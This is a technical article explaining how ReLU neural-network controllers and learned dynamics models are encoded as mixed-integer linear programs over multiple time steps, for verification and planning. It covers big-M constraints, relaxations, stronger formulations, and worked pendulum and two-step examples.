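# Mixed-integer linear programming encodings of multi-step ReLU controller and dynamics networks

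## Neural controllers, neural plant models and mixed-integer programs

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. Planners use MILPs for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to build a warehouse. Researchers also use them to reason about neural networks, because a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), the most common kind of artificial neuron, can be encoded exactly as an MILP. In control engineering, one network may steer a physical system while a second predicts how that system responds. A single MILP can encode several time steps of their interaction, and a general-purpose solver can then search for a dangerous trajectory or the best sequence of actions.

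### The closed loop

The plant is the system being controlled. At time step t, it has a state xₜ, which is a short list of numbers. A controller π maps the state to an action, uₜ = π(xₜ), and the plant moves to the next state, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ). This is called a closed loop because the new state feeds back into the controller. Repeating this process from a starting state x₀ generates a trajectory x₀, x₁, …, x_T, where the horizon T is the number of steps under study. Time is discrete, so the model does not describe what happens between steps.

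The running picture will be a pendulum that pivots about one end. The controller applies a torque to swing it upright and hold it there. The task's documentation, Gymnasium's *Pendulum*, limits the torque to the range from −2 to 2 and the angular velocity to the range from −8 to 8. Two numbers make up the state: the angle θ, which is zero when the pendulum is upright, and the angular velocity ω. Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, write down the motion over a step of 1/20 of a second. With their constants filled in (gravity 10, mass and length 1), and for torques within the limits, the equations reduce to

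ω′ = ω + 0.75 sin θ + 0.15 u

θ′ = θ + ω′/20

The sine term represents gravity, which pulls a leaning pendulum further over, and the last term of the first line represents the motor. Suppose the pendulum leans slightly, with θ = 0.049 and ω = 0.115, and the controller applies a torque of −1.54. One step later, ω is −0.079 and θ is 0.045, so the pendulum has started to swing back.

Throughout, the controller network π is a trained ReLU network with fixed weights. The function f can also be a trained network, for two different reasons.

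Often nobody has a good formula for a system's dynamics. Wu, Say and Sanner (2019), in *Scalable Planning with Deep Neural Network Learned Transition Models*, give the examples of a reservoir, where evaporation depends on the volume of water, the shape of the bed and the weather, and a heated building, where heat flow between rooms is nearly impossible to work out from the floor plan. But sensors supply plenty of records of which state followed which action, and a network can learn from these. Contact and soft materials pose the same problem in robotics. Shen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *BaB-ND*, learn the dynamics of pushed objects and rope from observations.

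The pendulum illustrates the other reason. Its formula is known but contains a sine, which a linear program cannot contain. Akintunde and colleagues therefore trained ReLU networks to approximate the sine and cosine functions and combined their outputs linearly with the rest of the equations. Either way, the result is a dynamics network, which maps the current state and action to a predicted next state. *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2021) notes that such models save much modelling work but make it harder to derive control laws, especially safe ones, than analytical models do.

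### Why a ReLU network is piecewise linear

A ReLU computes max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each layer of a ReLU network takes the previous layer's output vector h, computes the weighted sums Wh + b, and applies a ReLU to each. The weighted sum that enters a ReLU is called its pre-activation. The output layer usually has no ReLU and returns the weighted sums.

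The pendulum's torque limit happens to be a tiny ReLU network. To clip a requested torque u to the range from −2 to 2, compute

ReLU(u + 2) − ReLU(u − 2) − 2.

When u is below −2, both neurons are off and the result is −2. When u is between −2 and 2, only the first is on and the result is u. When u is above 2, both are on, the two copies of u cancel, and the result is 2. The graph has three straight pieces, one for each on/off pattern that can occur. The fourth pattern, with only the second neuron on, cannot occur because u would have to be both above 2 and below −2. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) uses a similar construction for any box-shaped limit on a controller's output.

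The same reasoning covers networks of any size. Once we fix which neurons are on, every ReLU either copies its pre-activation or outputs zero. Both operations are linear, so the whole network computes Tx + t, where the matrix T (not the horizon) and the vector t are fixed. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, call the set of inputs that share an on/off pattern a linear region. Each region is a polyhedron, because "this pre-activation is at least zero" is a linear inequality once the on/off pattern of the earlier layers is fixed. The formulas for two neighbouring regions agree on their shared border, so the output is continuous. Strictly speaking, the pieces are affine, since t need not be zero, but they are conventionally called linear.

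The composition of two piecewise-linear functions is piecewise linear. If π and f are both ReLU networks, then one step of the loop, x ↦ f(x, π(x)), is therefore piecewise linear, and so is the composition of T steps. *Tropical Geometry-based ReLU Lyapunov Function and Controller Synthesis* (2026) even treats "piecewise linear" and "ReLU neural network" as equivalent descriptions of closed-loop dynamics.

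The number of linear pieces in a ReLU network can grow exponentially with depth. Huchette and colleagues describe a layer of four neurons whose combined output zigzags between 0 and 1 in four linear pieces. Feeding that output into a second copy of the layer gives 16 pieces, and L copies give 4^L. Running a dynamics network for many steps composes it in the same way, so a one-dimensional plant with that zigzag as its f would have more than a million pieces after ten steps. Real networks need not have this many, but listing the pieces one by one is impractical as a general method. A mixed-integer program avoids the list by giving a neuron a binary variable that indicates whether it is on, so that a few constraints per neuron describe all the pieces.

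### Linear programs, mixed-integer programs and the relaxation

A linear program minimises cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b, where the unknowns, the entries of x, can take any real values that satisfy the constraints. Solvers handle very large linear programs, and some algorithms solve them in time polynomial in the size of the problem. A mixed-integer linear program also requires some of the unknowns to be integers. In the encodings of ReLU networks, these integer unknowns are all binary, 0 or 1. The integer requirement makes the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm is known, and few people expect one.

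Dropping the whole-number requirement gives a linear program called the LP relaxation. A binary variable can then take any value from 0 to 1, including 0.5, even though a neuron cannot be half on. Rounding the relaxation's solution can give a point that violates the constraints, as a two-variable example in lecture slides from the Polytechnic University of Catalonia (UPC) shows. The example maximises x + y subject to −2x + 2y ≥ 1 and −8x + 10y ≤ 13, with x and y whole and non-negative. The best whole-number point is (1, 2), with value 3. The relaxation has its optimum at (4, 4.5), with value 8.5, and neither (4, 4) nor (4, 5) satisfies the constraints.

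The relaxation gives a bound on the true optimum. It keeps every whole-number solution as a candidate and adds others, so in a maximisation problem its optimum is never below the true one. The difference between the two optima is the relaxation gap.

### Branch and bound

Solvers use these bounds to prove optimality by branch and bound, a search that fixes the binary variables one at a time. An example is the problem of maximising 2a + 4b subject to 4a + 3b ≤ 5, with a and b binary.

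The relaxation of the whole problem has its optimum at a = 0.5, b = 1, with value 5. No solution can have a higher value, but a must be a whole number, so the search splits the problem on a. With a = 0, the relaxation gives b = 1 and a value of 4. Both variables are whole, so this point becomes the incumbent, the best solution found so far. With a = 1, the constraint limits b to at most 1/3, and the relaxation's value is 3.33. Although b is fractional here, the solver can discard this branch without trying b = 0 or b = 1, because any whole-number solution in it has a value of at most 3.33, below the incumbent's 4. The optimum is therefore a = 0, b = 1.

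With two variables this saves little, since there are only four assignments to check. In *Integer programming solvers*, Vitercik (2024) solves a problem with four binary variables using five linear programs instead of checking all 16 assignments. The search discards one branch because its relaxation reaches only 17.66, below the incumbent of 18, and another because its constraints contradict one another. Vitercik estimates that checking every assignment of 60 binary variables would take 31 years at a billion assignments a second. Akintunde and colleagues' program for a single step of the pendulum has 246 binary variables, and the solver took about 50 milliseconds.

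A search that runs out of time can still provide bounds on the optimum. Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming Basics* explains that, for minimisation problems, the incumbent gives an upper bound and the lowest relaxation value among the open branches gives a lower bound. The solver reports the difference as its gap, and a gap of zero proves that the incumbent is optimal. This gap shrinks as the search goes on, whereas the relaxation gap above is a property of the formulation. Commercial solvers also use other techniques, including extra constraints that cut off fractional points and heuristics that look for good incumbents early.

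### Two uses of one encoding

Verification checks whether any state in a given initial set leads to a bad trajectory. The controller network is part of the program, and the starting state is the unknown. The constraints describe the initial set, T steps of both networks, and the condition that makes a trajectory bad. If the solver finds values that satisfy all of them, those values give the starting state, the actions and every later state of a counterexample. If the solver proves that no such values exist, then no starting state in the set leads to a bad trajectory under the model. Simulation alone cannot prove this, because the set usually contains infinitely many states.

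Akintunde and colleagues tried this on the pendulum with starting angles between 0 and π/64 and starting velocities between 0 and 0.3. They found that the angle could still be π/100 (about 0.031) or more after two steps. The solver returned a run that begins at θ = 0.049 and ω = 0.115, applies torques of −1.54 and then −0.93, and ends at θ = 0.037. The controller was pushing in the right direction but had too little time. With enough steps, the angle could no longer be at or above the threshold, and thresholds closer to upright required more steps.

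In control, the starting state is the plant's known current state and the actions are the unknowns, so the program doesn't need the controller network. It minimises a total penalty, the sum of c(xₜ, uₜ) over the horizon, subject to the dynamics network and the limits on the actions. For the pendulum, Gymnasium penalises each step by θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001u². A mixed-integer linear program would have to replace the squares with something like absolute values, although solvers such as Gurobi also accept quadratic objectives.

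*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) formulates both verification and planning for a verifier that propagates bounds through the networks, so neither problem requires mixed-integer programming. The two problems do make different demands on any kind of solver. According to Shen and colleagues, verification needs only a sound lower bound on the objective, whereas planning needs a concrete sequence of actions. An interrupted search may therefore be good enough for control, where an incumbent within a few per cent of the optimum is a usable plan. It may be useless for verification, because the question remains open if the solver has found no counterexample and its bound does not yet exclude one.

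### What "exact" means

Schwan and colleagues formally define a set of linear constraints as representing a function exactly if a pair (x, u) lies on the function's graph precisely when some choice of auxiliary continuous and binary variables satisfies the constraints together with x and u. The program therefore contains every input-output pair of the network and no others. They also prove that composition preserves this property, which allows networks to be chained over many time steps. For the closed loop, Akintunde and colleagues prove that the program for n steps has a solution if and only if some initial state reaches the target set in n steps.

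Many competing methods can prove that a model is safe or that it is unsafe, but not both. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) computes regions that are guaranteed to contain every state the model can reach but may also contain states it cannot. If such a region contains no unsafe states, the model is safe. If it does contain some, the controller may be at fault, or the region may simply be too large. An exact mixed-integer program removes this ambiguity about the networks.

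The solver's answer is a true trajectory of the two networks, but it can still be wrong about the plant. Huchette and colleagues distinguish problems in which the network is itself the object of interest from problems in which it is a proxy for something else. A closed-loop program contains both kinds of network, since the controller network will run on the machine, while the dynamics network only approximates the physics. In the pendulum run above, the solver's trajectory has an angular velocity of −0.075 after the first torque of −1.54, whereas the pendulum's own equations give −0.079 from the same start and with the same torque. After the second torque, the figures are −0.176 and −0.185. Rounding in the published figures is too small to explain these discrepancies, but a sine network whose output is about 0.006 too high would produce both.

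## Encoding one ReLU with a binary variable

The program for a closed loop repeats one group of constraints for every ReLU at every time step. A neuron with pre-activation p has output y = max(0, p). Since p = w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ + b is linear in the previous layer's outputs h, only the maximum needs a special encoding.

### The four inequalities

Suppose that p always lies between two known numbers, L below zero and U above it. Let s be a binary variable that equals 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. Four inequalities then describe the neuron:

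y ≥ 0

y ≥ p

y ≤ p − L(1 − s)

y ≤ Us

The inequalities without s keep the output from falling below max(0, p), and the two with s keep it from rising above.

When s = 1, the constraint y ≤ p − L(1 − s) becomes y ≤ p, which together with y ≥ p gives y = p. The constraint y ≤ U has no effect because p never exceeds U, and y ≥ 0 rules out negative values of p. When s = 0, the constraint y ≤ Us becomes y ≤ 0, which together with y ≥ 0 gives y = 0, and y ≥ p rules out positive values of p. The remaining inequality, y ≤ p − L, holds because p is never below L. At p = 0, either value of s works, and both give y = 0.

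L and U are called big-M constants, because each is big enough to switch off a constraint that should not apply.

The pendulum's torque limit contains the neuron ReLU(u + 2), where u is the torque the controller requests. If requests range from −5 to 5, then p = u + 2 ranges from −3 to 7, and the inequalities with s become y ≤ u + 2 + 3(1 − s) and y ≤ 7s. For a request of −1.54, p is 0.46. Setting s = 0 would require y to be at most 0 and at least 0.46, so s must be 1 and y is 0.46. For a request of −3, p is −1. Setting s = 1 would require y to be at most −1 and at least 0, so s must be 0.

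Some papers write the same constraints differently. Fang and Serra (2026), in *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks*, write the pre-activation as p = y − q, where the positive part y and the negative part q are both non-negative. They then require y ≤ Us and q ≤ −L(1 − s), so at most one part can be nonzero. Replacing q with y − p gives the four inequalities above.

### Where the encoding came from

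The mathematics predates its use in neural networks. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (Plate, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2014 study by Joseph-Duran and colleagues that used max(0, x) to represent sewage overflow.

In *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, Lomuscio and Maganti (2017) gave an early formal version of this encoding for networks, using one binary variable per ReLU and a single large constant M in place of L and U. They proved that the encoding is exact for a single network, then applied it to a controller with three hidden layers of 16 neurons that balances a pole on a moving cart. In one test, the pole leaned by four to five degrees, the cart was near the middle of its track, and both were moving slowly. The solver found no such state in which the network's output did not favor the correct push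 by a wide margin. The test checked single decisions and did not model the cart's motion. Lomuscio and Maganti later worked with Akintunde on the pendulum, where the program includes the motion.

Other groups adopted the encoding at about the same time. Cheng and colleagues (2017) used it to bound the disturbance that a network can tolerate, Tjeng and colleagues (2017) to verify image classifiers, and Fischetti and Jo (2018) to find adversarial examples, slightly altered inputs that a network misclassifies. Fang and Serra also name Say and colleagues (2017), who embedded learned state transitions for heating, navigation and reservoir control. Theirs was an early program built on dynamics networks. According to *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026), the big-M formulation is still the most widely used.

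### Stable neurons need no binary variable

A neuron is unstable if L < 0 < U, since its pre-activation can then have either sign. Otherwise it is stable. If L ≥ 0, the pre-activation is never negative, so the single equation y = p replaces all four inequalities. If U ≤ 0, the pre-activation is never positive, so y = 0. Neither case needs a binary variable, so the solver does not branch on stable neurons.

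Whether a neuron is stable depends on the range of inputs as well as the weights. Suppose the controller's request u is always between −1 and 1. In the torque limit ReLU(u + 2) − ReLU(u − 2) − 2, the first neuron's pre-activation then lies between 1 and 3, and the second's between −3 and −1. Both neurons are stable, so the formula reduces to (u + 2) − 0 − 2 = u and needs no binary variables. Plate and colleagues note that if every neuron in a layer is stable, the layer can be merged into the next one by matrix multiplication.

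### The relaxation is a triangle

For an unstable neuron, the LP relaxation lets s take any value from 0 to 1. Eliminating s shows which outputs this permits. The inequality y ≤ Us requires s to be at least y/U. Since L is negative, y ≤ p − L(1 − s) requires s to be at most (p − L − y)/(−L). A suitable s therefore exists when

y/U ≤ (p − L − y)/(−L).

The limits 0 ≤ s ≤ 1 exclude nothing further. Multiplying out and collecting the terms in y gives

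y ≤ U(p − L)/(U − L).

On a graph of y against p, this is the straight line from (L, 0) to (U, U). Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ p, it encloses a triangle whose third corner is the origin. The true ReLU follows the two lower edges, while the relaxation allows every point in the triangle.

The excess, the height of the upper edge above the true output, is greatest at p = 0, where it equals −LU/(U − L). With limits of −1 and 1 the excess is 0.5, and with limits of −100 and 100 it is 50. The formula also equals 1/(1/|L| + 1/U), which is always less than the smaller of |L| and U. A neuron with limits −1 and 100 has an excess of only 0.99, so one limit close to zero is enough to keep the relaxation fairly tight.

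The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph, so no valid linear constraints on p and y alone can tighten it. In *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, Anderson, Huchette and colleagues call a formulation ideal if s is 0 or 1 at every corner of its relaxation. The four inequalities are ideal for a neuron whose only input is p.

Combining ideal neurons does not generally give an ideal network, as the torque limit shows. If requests again range from −5 to 5 and the controller requests zero torque, the correct output is zero. In the relaxation, the first neuron can output anything from 2 to 3.5 and the second anything from 0 to 1.5, so the limited torque can be anything from −1.5 to 1.5. The smallest convex region around the graph of the complete torque limit allows only −0.86 to 0.86. The relaxation's range is wider because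 it treats the two neurons separately, although both depend on the same request.

### Constants that are too large or too small

A loose relaxation allows values that the network cannot produce, so branch and bound discards fewer branches. Suppose the solver must determine whether a neuron's output can be 1 or more in a branch where the other constraints fix p at 0. The true output is 0. With limits of ±1, the relaxation allows at most 0.5, and the solver discards the branch immediately. With limits of ±100, it allows up to 50, so the solver has to branch on s to rule out an output of 1 or more, and each such split can double the work below it.

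Large constants also make it harder to choose where to branch. In an example from Fang and Serra, a neuron with U = 1000 can output 1 in the relaxation with s = 0.001, although the exact encoding requires s = 1 for any positive output. If many binary variables have values this close to zero, the solver has little indication of which neurons matter. Very large constants can also cause numerical trouble, because solvers accept values of s that differ slightly from 0 or 1.

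Plate and colleagues measured the effect of tightening the constants on 1,080 networks trained to approximate three standard test functions of two variables. They gave Gurobi up to 300 seconds to minimise each network's output. Tightening roughly halved the distance between L and U and raised the share of stable neurons by 5.5 percentage points on average. On problems that Gurobi solved both with and without tightening, the typical solve time fell to 57% of the original. The number of problems solved within the limit rose little, so tightening mostly sped up problems that Gurobi could already solve. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) warns that the constants may grow exponentially with the number of layers, which is a particular concern for a program that chains networks over many time steps.

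This is also why modern versions give each neuron its own limits. Lomuscio and Maganti use a single M, which has to be large enough for every neuron in the network. If one neuron's pre-activation can reach 100, then M is also 100 for a neuron with true limits of ±1, and that neuron's excess rises from 0.5 to 50.

Constants that are too small are more dangerous, because they make the encoding incorrect. The four inequalities imply p ≤ U when s = 1 and p ≥ L when s = 0, so they exclude any pre-activation outside these limits. Suppose the modeller assumes that torque requests never exceed 5 and sets U = 7 for ReLU(u + 2), but in some state the controller requests 6. Then p = 8, so y must be at least 8, but it can be at most 7 if s = 1 and at most 0 if s = 0. The program therefore excludes every trajectory through that state. If the only unsafe trajectory is among them, the solver reports that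 the loop is safe, and its output gives no sign of the mistake.

Increasing the constants until the answer stops changing does not guarantee that they are valid. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) cites a counterexample by Pineda and Morales in which natural procedures of this kind fail to find valid constants for a bilevel problem, where one optimisation problem contains another. Valid constants are easier to find for ReLU networks with bounded inputs, because simple arithmetic on the weights gives limits that are certain to be valid, though they may be loose.

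### Why the triangle is loose in the neuron's inputs

Even the tightest L and U leave a gap when a neuron has several inputs. Anderson and colleagues give an example with two inputs, h₁ and h₂, each between 0 and 1, and p = h₁ + h₂ − 1.5. The tightest bounds are L = −1.5 and U = 0.5. At the input (1, 0), p is −0.5 and the true output is 0, but the upper edge of the triangle allows values up to 0.25.

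Points on the triangle's upper edge are averages of its endpoints. A pre-activation of −0.5 is halfway between −1.5, at input (0, 0), and 0.5, at input (1, 1), and the average of their outputs, 0 and 0.5, is 0.25. Any convex relaxation must therefore allow an output of 0.25 at (0.5, 0.5), the average of the two inputs. The input (1, 0) has the same pre-activation, but it is a corner of the square and not an average of other permitted inputs, so a convex relaxation could give the exact output there. The big-M relaxation also allows 0.25 at (1, 0), because its constraints depend on the inputs only through their weighted sum.

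A constraint that uses the inputs separately can remove the error. The neuron is off when h₂ = 0, and its output is at most 0.5 when h₂ = 1. Because a ReLU's graph bends upwards, the output between these two cases cannot exceed the straight line connecting them. So y ≤ 0.5h₂ holds for every real input, and it forces y = 0 at (1, 0).

The gap grows with the number of inputs. Anderson and colleagues consider a neuron that sums an even number of inputs, each between −γ and γ. With 100 inputs and γ = 1, the exact bounds on the sum are ±100. If half the inputs are 1 and the other half are −1, the sum and the output are both zero, but the big-M relaxation permits an output of 50. Changing the big-M constants can't reduce this gap because they already equal the exact bounds.

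### Stronger formulations

Anderson and colleagues describe two ways to obtain the tightest possible relaxation of a single neuron whose inputs each have a fixed range.

The extended formulation adds variables by splitting the input vector h into two parts, h = h⁰ + h¹, whose ranges are scaled by 1 − s and s. The part h⁰ must satisfy the off condition, w·h⁰ + b(1 − s) ≤ 0, while the output is y = w·h¹ + bs ≥ 0. When s is 0 or 1, one part is zero and the other is the actual input. When s is fractional, the constraints describe an average of two inputs, one on each side of the ReLU's kink. At the input (1, 0) in the example above, the scaled ranges leave only h¹ = (s, 0), so y = s − 1.5s = −0.5s. Since y cannot be negative, s must be 0, which excludes the false output of 0.25.

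This formulation needs a copy of every input for every neuron. By Anderson and colleagues' formula, the hidden part of a network with four inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons each would need 10,604 continuous variables, compared with 204 in the big-M formulation.

The other approach keeps the original variables and adds inequalities. For each input i, let aᵢ be the value in its range that makes wᵢhᵢ smallest and cᵢ the value that makes it largest. Every subset I of the inputs then gives a valid inequality:

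y ≤ Σ wᵢ(hᵢ − aᵢ(1 − s)) + (b + Σ wᵢcᵢ)s,

where the first sum runs over the inputs in I and the second over the rest. If I contains every input, this is y ≤ p − L(1 − s), and if I is empty, it is y ≤ Us. The big-M formulation therefore uses just two members of the family. In the two-input example, the subset that contains only h₂ gives y ≤ h₂ − 0.5s. Adding this to y ≤ 0.5s gives 2y ≤ h₂, which is the constraint y ≤ 0.5h₂ found above.

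A neuron with n inputs has 2ⁿ of these inequalities, too many to write down when n is 100. But the solver can start with the big-M formulation and add the others as needed. Given a solution of the relaxation, it compares wᵢ(hᵢ − aᵢ(1 − s)) with wᵢcᵢs for each input and puts i in I if the first is smaller. A single pass through the inputs finds the most violated inequality, if any is violated. The solver adds it to the program and solves the relaxation again.

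Anderson and colleagues tested the formulations on 100 verification problems for a network that classifies handwritten digits, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. The average time was 1,233 seconds for big-M, 890 for the extended formulation and 174 for big-M with the added inequalities. For a second network, trained to have many weights near zero, the averages were 994, 1,253 and 14 seconds. The added inequalities made big-M much faster on both networks, but the extended formulation was slower than big-M on the second, despite its tighter relaxation.

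Tsay, Kronqvist and colleagues, in *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, propose a compromise between the big-M and extended formulations. They divide a neuron's inputs into N groups and apply the extended formulation to the weighted sums of these groups instead of to the n individual inputs. The relaxation is the same as big-M's when there is only one group, and is the tightest possible for the neuron when each input has its own group. Splitting a group always makes the relaxation tighter and the program larger.

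| Formulation of a neuron with n inputs | Extra continuous variables | Constraints | Relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-M | None | 4 | Triangle in p and y |
| Partition into N groups | N | Proportional to N | Between big-M and the tightest |
| Extended | n | Proportional to n | Tightest for one neuron |
| Inequality family | None | Up to about 2ⁿ, few of them in use | Tightest for one neuron |

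Tsay and colleagues sort the inputs by weight and group those with similar weights, because an input with a weight of 1 has almost no influence on the constraints for a group that also contains a weight of 100. When the groups were random or deliberately uneven, using more of them made performance worse.

The experiments looked for the most damaging small change to an image. For a digit classifier with two layers of 100 neurons, big-M solved 38 of 100 problems within an hour, two groups solved 59 and four groups solved 48. For a network of the same shape trained on colour photographs, big-M solved 62, two groups solved 69 and four groups solved 85, but performance declined again at around seven groups. The best number of groups therefore varies between networks. Across all tasks, the partition formulations solved 25% more problems than big-M.

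All these figures come from image classifiers, whose neurons often have many more inputs than those of a small controller. In *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, Sosnin and Tsay (2024) tested the partition relaxation in a closed loop. They used it to compute L and U when bounding the states that a linear plant could reach in four steps under each of 100 trained controllers with six layers of 10 neurons. Compared with the big-M relaxation, using four groups raised the average time spent computing L and U from 9 to 85 seconds but cut the average time for the main problem from 423 to 272 seconds. The number of problems solved within an hour rose from 86 to 96.

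### Indicator constraints and other solver features

Many solvers let the user replace the constants with indicator constraints, which are linear constraints that apply only when a binary variable has a given value. For a ReLU, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ p stay as they are, and two indicator constraints replace the rest: if s = 0 then y ≤ 0, and if s = 1 then y ≤ p. Fang and Serra credit this version to Fischetti and Jo and recommend it as a convenience, since the user no longer risks choosing a constant that is too small.

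Another option avoids s by using a special ordered set of type 1 (SOS1), a list of variables of which at most one may be nonzero. The solver can branch directly on which one that is. For a ReLU, the list consists of the positive part y and the negative part y − p. *MathOptAI.jl* (2025) describes a package for embedding trained models in optimisation problems, and the package offers this encoding.

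Software often reintroduces big-M constants when it converts SOS1 or indicator constraints for a solver that does not support them. HiGHS does not support SOS1 constraints, so the modelling language JuMP converts them into an equivalent mixed-integer form if the variables have bounds. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes an automatic conversion of indicator constraints to big-M for the solver SYMPHONY, which lacks them, and notes that solving speed can depend on how tight the resulting constants are.

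The evidence on speed is mixed. Grimstad and Andersson, in *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs*, warned in 2019 that indicator constraints tend to produce very hard problems, even for the best solvers of the time. In the sewer study, however, specially designed branching rules outperformed standard mixed-integer modelling. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* compares big-M with SOS1 branching for bilevel problems and finds that neither is better in general. Recent computational work on ReLU networks, such as that of Plate and colleagues, has concentrated on improving the big-M constants. This is a sensible priority for closed loops because the states and actions usually have known ranges, which makes valid limits easy to obtain, and because explicit constants let the modeller supply tighter limits than the solver might derive.

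## Joining the two networks and copying them across time steps

To describe a controller network steering a dynamics network for T steps, the modeller writes the four ReLU inequalities for every neuron at every step. Linear equations then pass values from one network to the other and from each step to the next, which gives the unrolled program.

### One time step

Each step needs variables for the current state xₜ, the action uₜ and the next state xₜ₊₁, plus an output variable and a binary variable for every ReLU in both networks. The controller takes xₜ as input. Its output layer has no ReLU, so a linear equation sets each component of uₜ equal to a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. The dynamics network takes xₜ and uₜ as input, and its output layer gives xₜ₊₁ through linear equations of the same kind.

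Linking constraints set the controller's output equal to the dynamics network's action input, and the predicted next state equal to the following step's input. These equalities need no binary variables. Akintunde and colleagues write them as separate equations between differently named variables. A modeller can instead use one variable in both places, which gives the same program with fewer symbols.

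Both networks must take the same xₜ as input. Otherwise the solver could combine the controller's output for one state with the plant's response in another.

### Copying the step

To encode T steps, the modeller repeats this group T times and labels each variable with its time step. Each step's output state is the next step's input state, so the program has T actions and T + 1 states.

The same trained networks run at every step, so the weights have no time index. The binary variables need one because a neuron can be on at one step and off at the next. In *Reward Potentials for Planning with Learned Neural Network Transition Models*, Say, Sanner and Thiébaux (2019) write the weight between units i and j as w with only the subscripts i and j, and add a subscript t to each ReLU's output and binary variable. Their program plans actions, so it copies only the dynamics network.

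In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) draw the same structure as a graph, with one subgraph per step and the states as the nodes linking them. Their plant is also subject to disturbances, which could represent gusts of wind. Each step has its own disturbance variable, confined to a known set. If linear inequalities describe that set, a mixed-integer program can include the disturbances without extra binary variables. The solver can choose a different disturbance at each step, so a proof that no solution exists covers every possible sequence of disturbances.

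Engineers used this kind of construction before neural controllers existed. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) relates it to bounded-time model checking, which determines whether any run of a fixed length violates a requirement.

### A two-step program by hand

A plant with a single state variable x is small enough to write out in full. Suppose that the controller network is u = −ReLU(x), the dynamics network is

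x⁺ = 2·ReLU(x + u + 0.5) − 0.5,

where x⁺ is the next state, and the starting state x₀ can be anything from −1 to 1. Each network has one ReLU, so two steps need four binary variables.

Let yₜ be the output of the controller's neuron at step t and sₜ its binary variable, and let vₜ and rₜ play the same roles for the dynamics network's neuron. All four pre-activations lie between −1 and 1, as the calculation of the state range below confirms, so L = −1 and U = 1 are valid constants throughout. The constraints are then:

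| | Step 0 | Step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Controller neuron | y₀ ≥ 0 | y₁ ≥ 0 |
| | y₀ ≥ x₀ | y₁ ≥ x₁ |
| | y₀ ≤ x₀ + 1 − s₀ | y₁ ≤ x₁ + 1 − s₁ |
| | y₀ ≤ s₀ | y₁ ≤ s₁ |
| Action | u₀ = −y₀ | u₁ = −y₁ |
| Dynamics neuron | v₀ ≥ 0 | v₁ ≥ 0 |
| | v₀ ≥ x₀ + u₀ + 0.5 | v₁ ≥ x₁ + u₁ + 0.5 |
| | v₀ ≤ x₀ + u₀ + 1.5 − r₀ | v₁ ≤ x₁ + u₁ + 1.5 − r₁ |
| | v₀ ≤ r₀ | v₁ ≤ r₁ |
| Next state | x₁ = 2v₀ − 0.5 | x₂ = 2v₁ − 0.5 |

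The program also contains the constraints −1 ≤ x₀ ≤ 1 and s₀, r₀, s₁, r₁ ∈ {0, 1}. The two columns differ only in their time labels. The variable x₁ appears in both and is their only connection.

Fixing x₀ determines everything else, apart from a binary variable whose neuron has a pre-activation of exactly zero. The two ends of the initial range give these trajectories:

| | From x₀ = −1 | From x₀ = 1 |
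|---|---|---|
| Controller neuron, step 0 | y₀ = 0, s₀ = 0 | y₀ = 1, s₀ = 1 |
| Action | u₀ = 0 | u₀ = −1 |
| Dynamics pre-activation | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dynamics neuron, step 0 | v₀ = 0, r₀ = 0 | v₀ = 0.5, r₀ = 1 |
| State after one step | x₁ = −0.5 | x₁ = 0.5 |
| Controller neuron, step 1 | y₁ = 0, s₁ = 0 | y₁ = 0.5, s₁ = 1 |
| Action | u₁ = 0 | u₁ = −0.5 |
| Dynamics pre-activation | 0 | 0.5 |
| Dynamics neuron, step 1 | v₁ = 0, r₁ = 0 or 1 | v₁ = 0.5, r₁ = 1 |
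| State after two steps | x₂ = −0.5 | x₂ = 0.5 |

The controller cancels any positive x, so x + u is 0 when x is positive and x otherwise. For x between −1 and 1, this sum lies between −1 and 0, the dynamics network's pre-activation between −0.5 and 0.5, and its ReLU output between 0 and 0.5. The next state therefore lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Every value in that interval occurs, because x₁ = 2x₀ + 0.5 for starting states from −0.5 to 0. The states after one step again include everything from −0.5 to 0, so the same argument applies to the second step, and the exact range is [−0.5, 0.5] after each step.

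Both networks must receive the same state as input. Otherwise, the action u = 0, which is the controller's output for x = −1, could be applied at x = 1. The predicted next state would then be 2.5, far outside the true range.

The example also shows why the copies cannot share binary variables. From x₀ = −0.1, the controller's neuron is off and the state moves to 0.3. At the next step, the neuron is on, the action is −0.3 and the state moves to 0.5. This trajectory needs s₀ = 0 and s₁ = 1. A program with one variable s for both steps would exclude it, along with every other trajectory that starts strictly between −0.25 and 0.

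Only six of the 16 possible combinations of values for the four binary variables allow a solution here. For instance, if s₀ = 1, then x₀ is at least zero, so the dynamics network's pre-activation is 0.5 and r₀ must be 1. The encoding doesn't state such implications explicitly, so the solver has to derive them through the relaxation or by branching.

### Why the program is exact

Akintunde and colleagues assume that linear constraints describe both the set of initial states and a set of target states. Their program for T steps consists of the initial set's constraints on x₀, T relabelled copies of the constraints for the controller and the plant, the linking constraints, and the target set's constraints on x_T. They prove that this program has a solution if and only if some initial state reaches the target set in exactly T steps.

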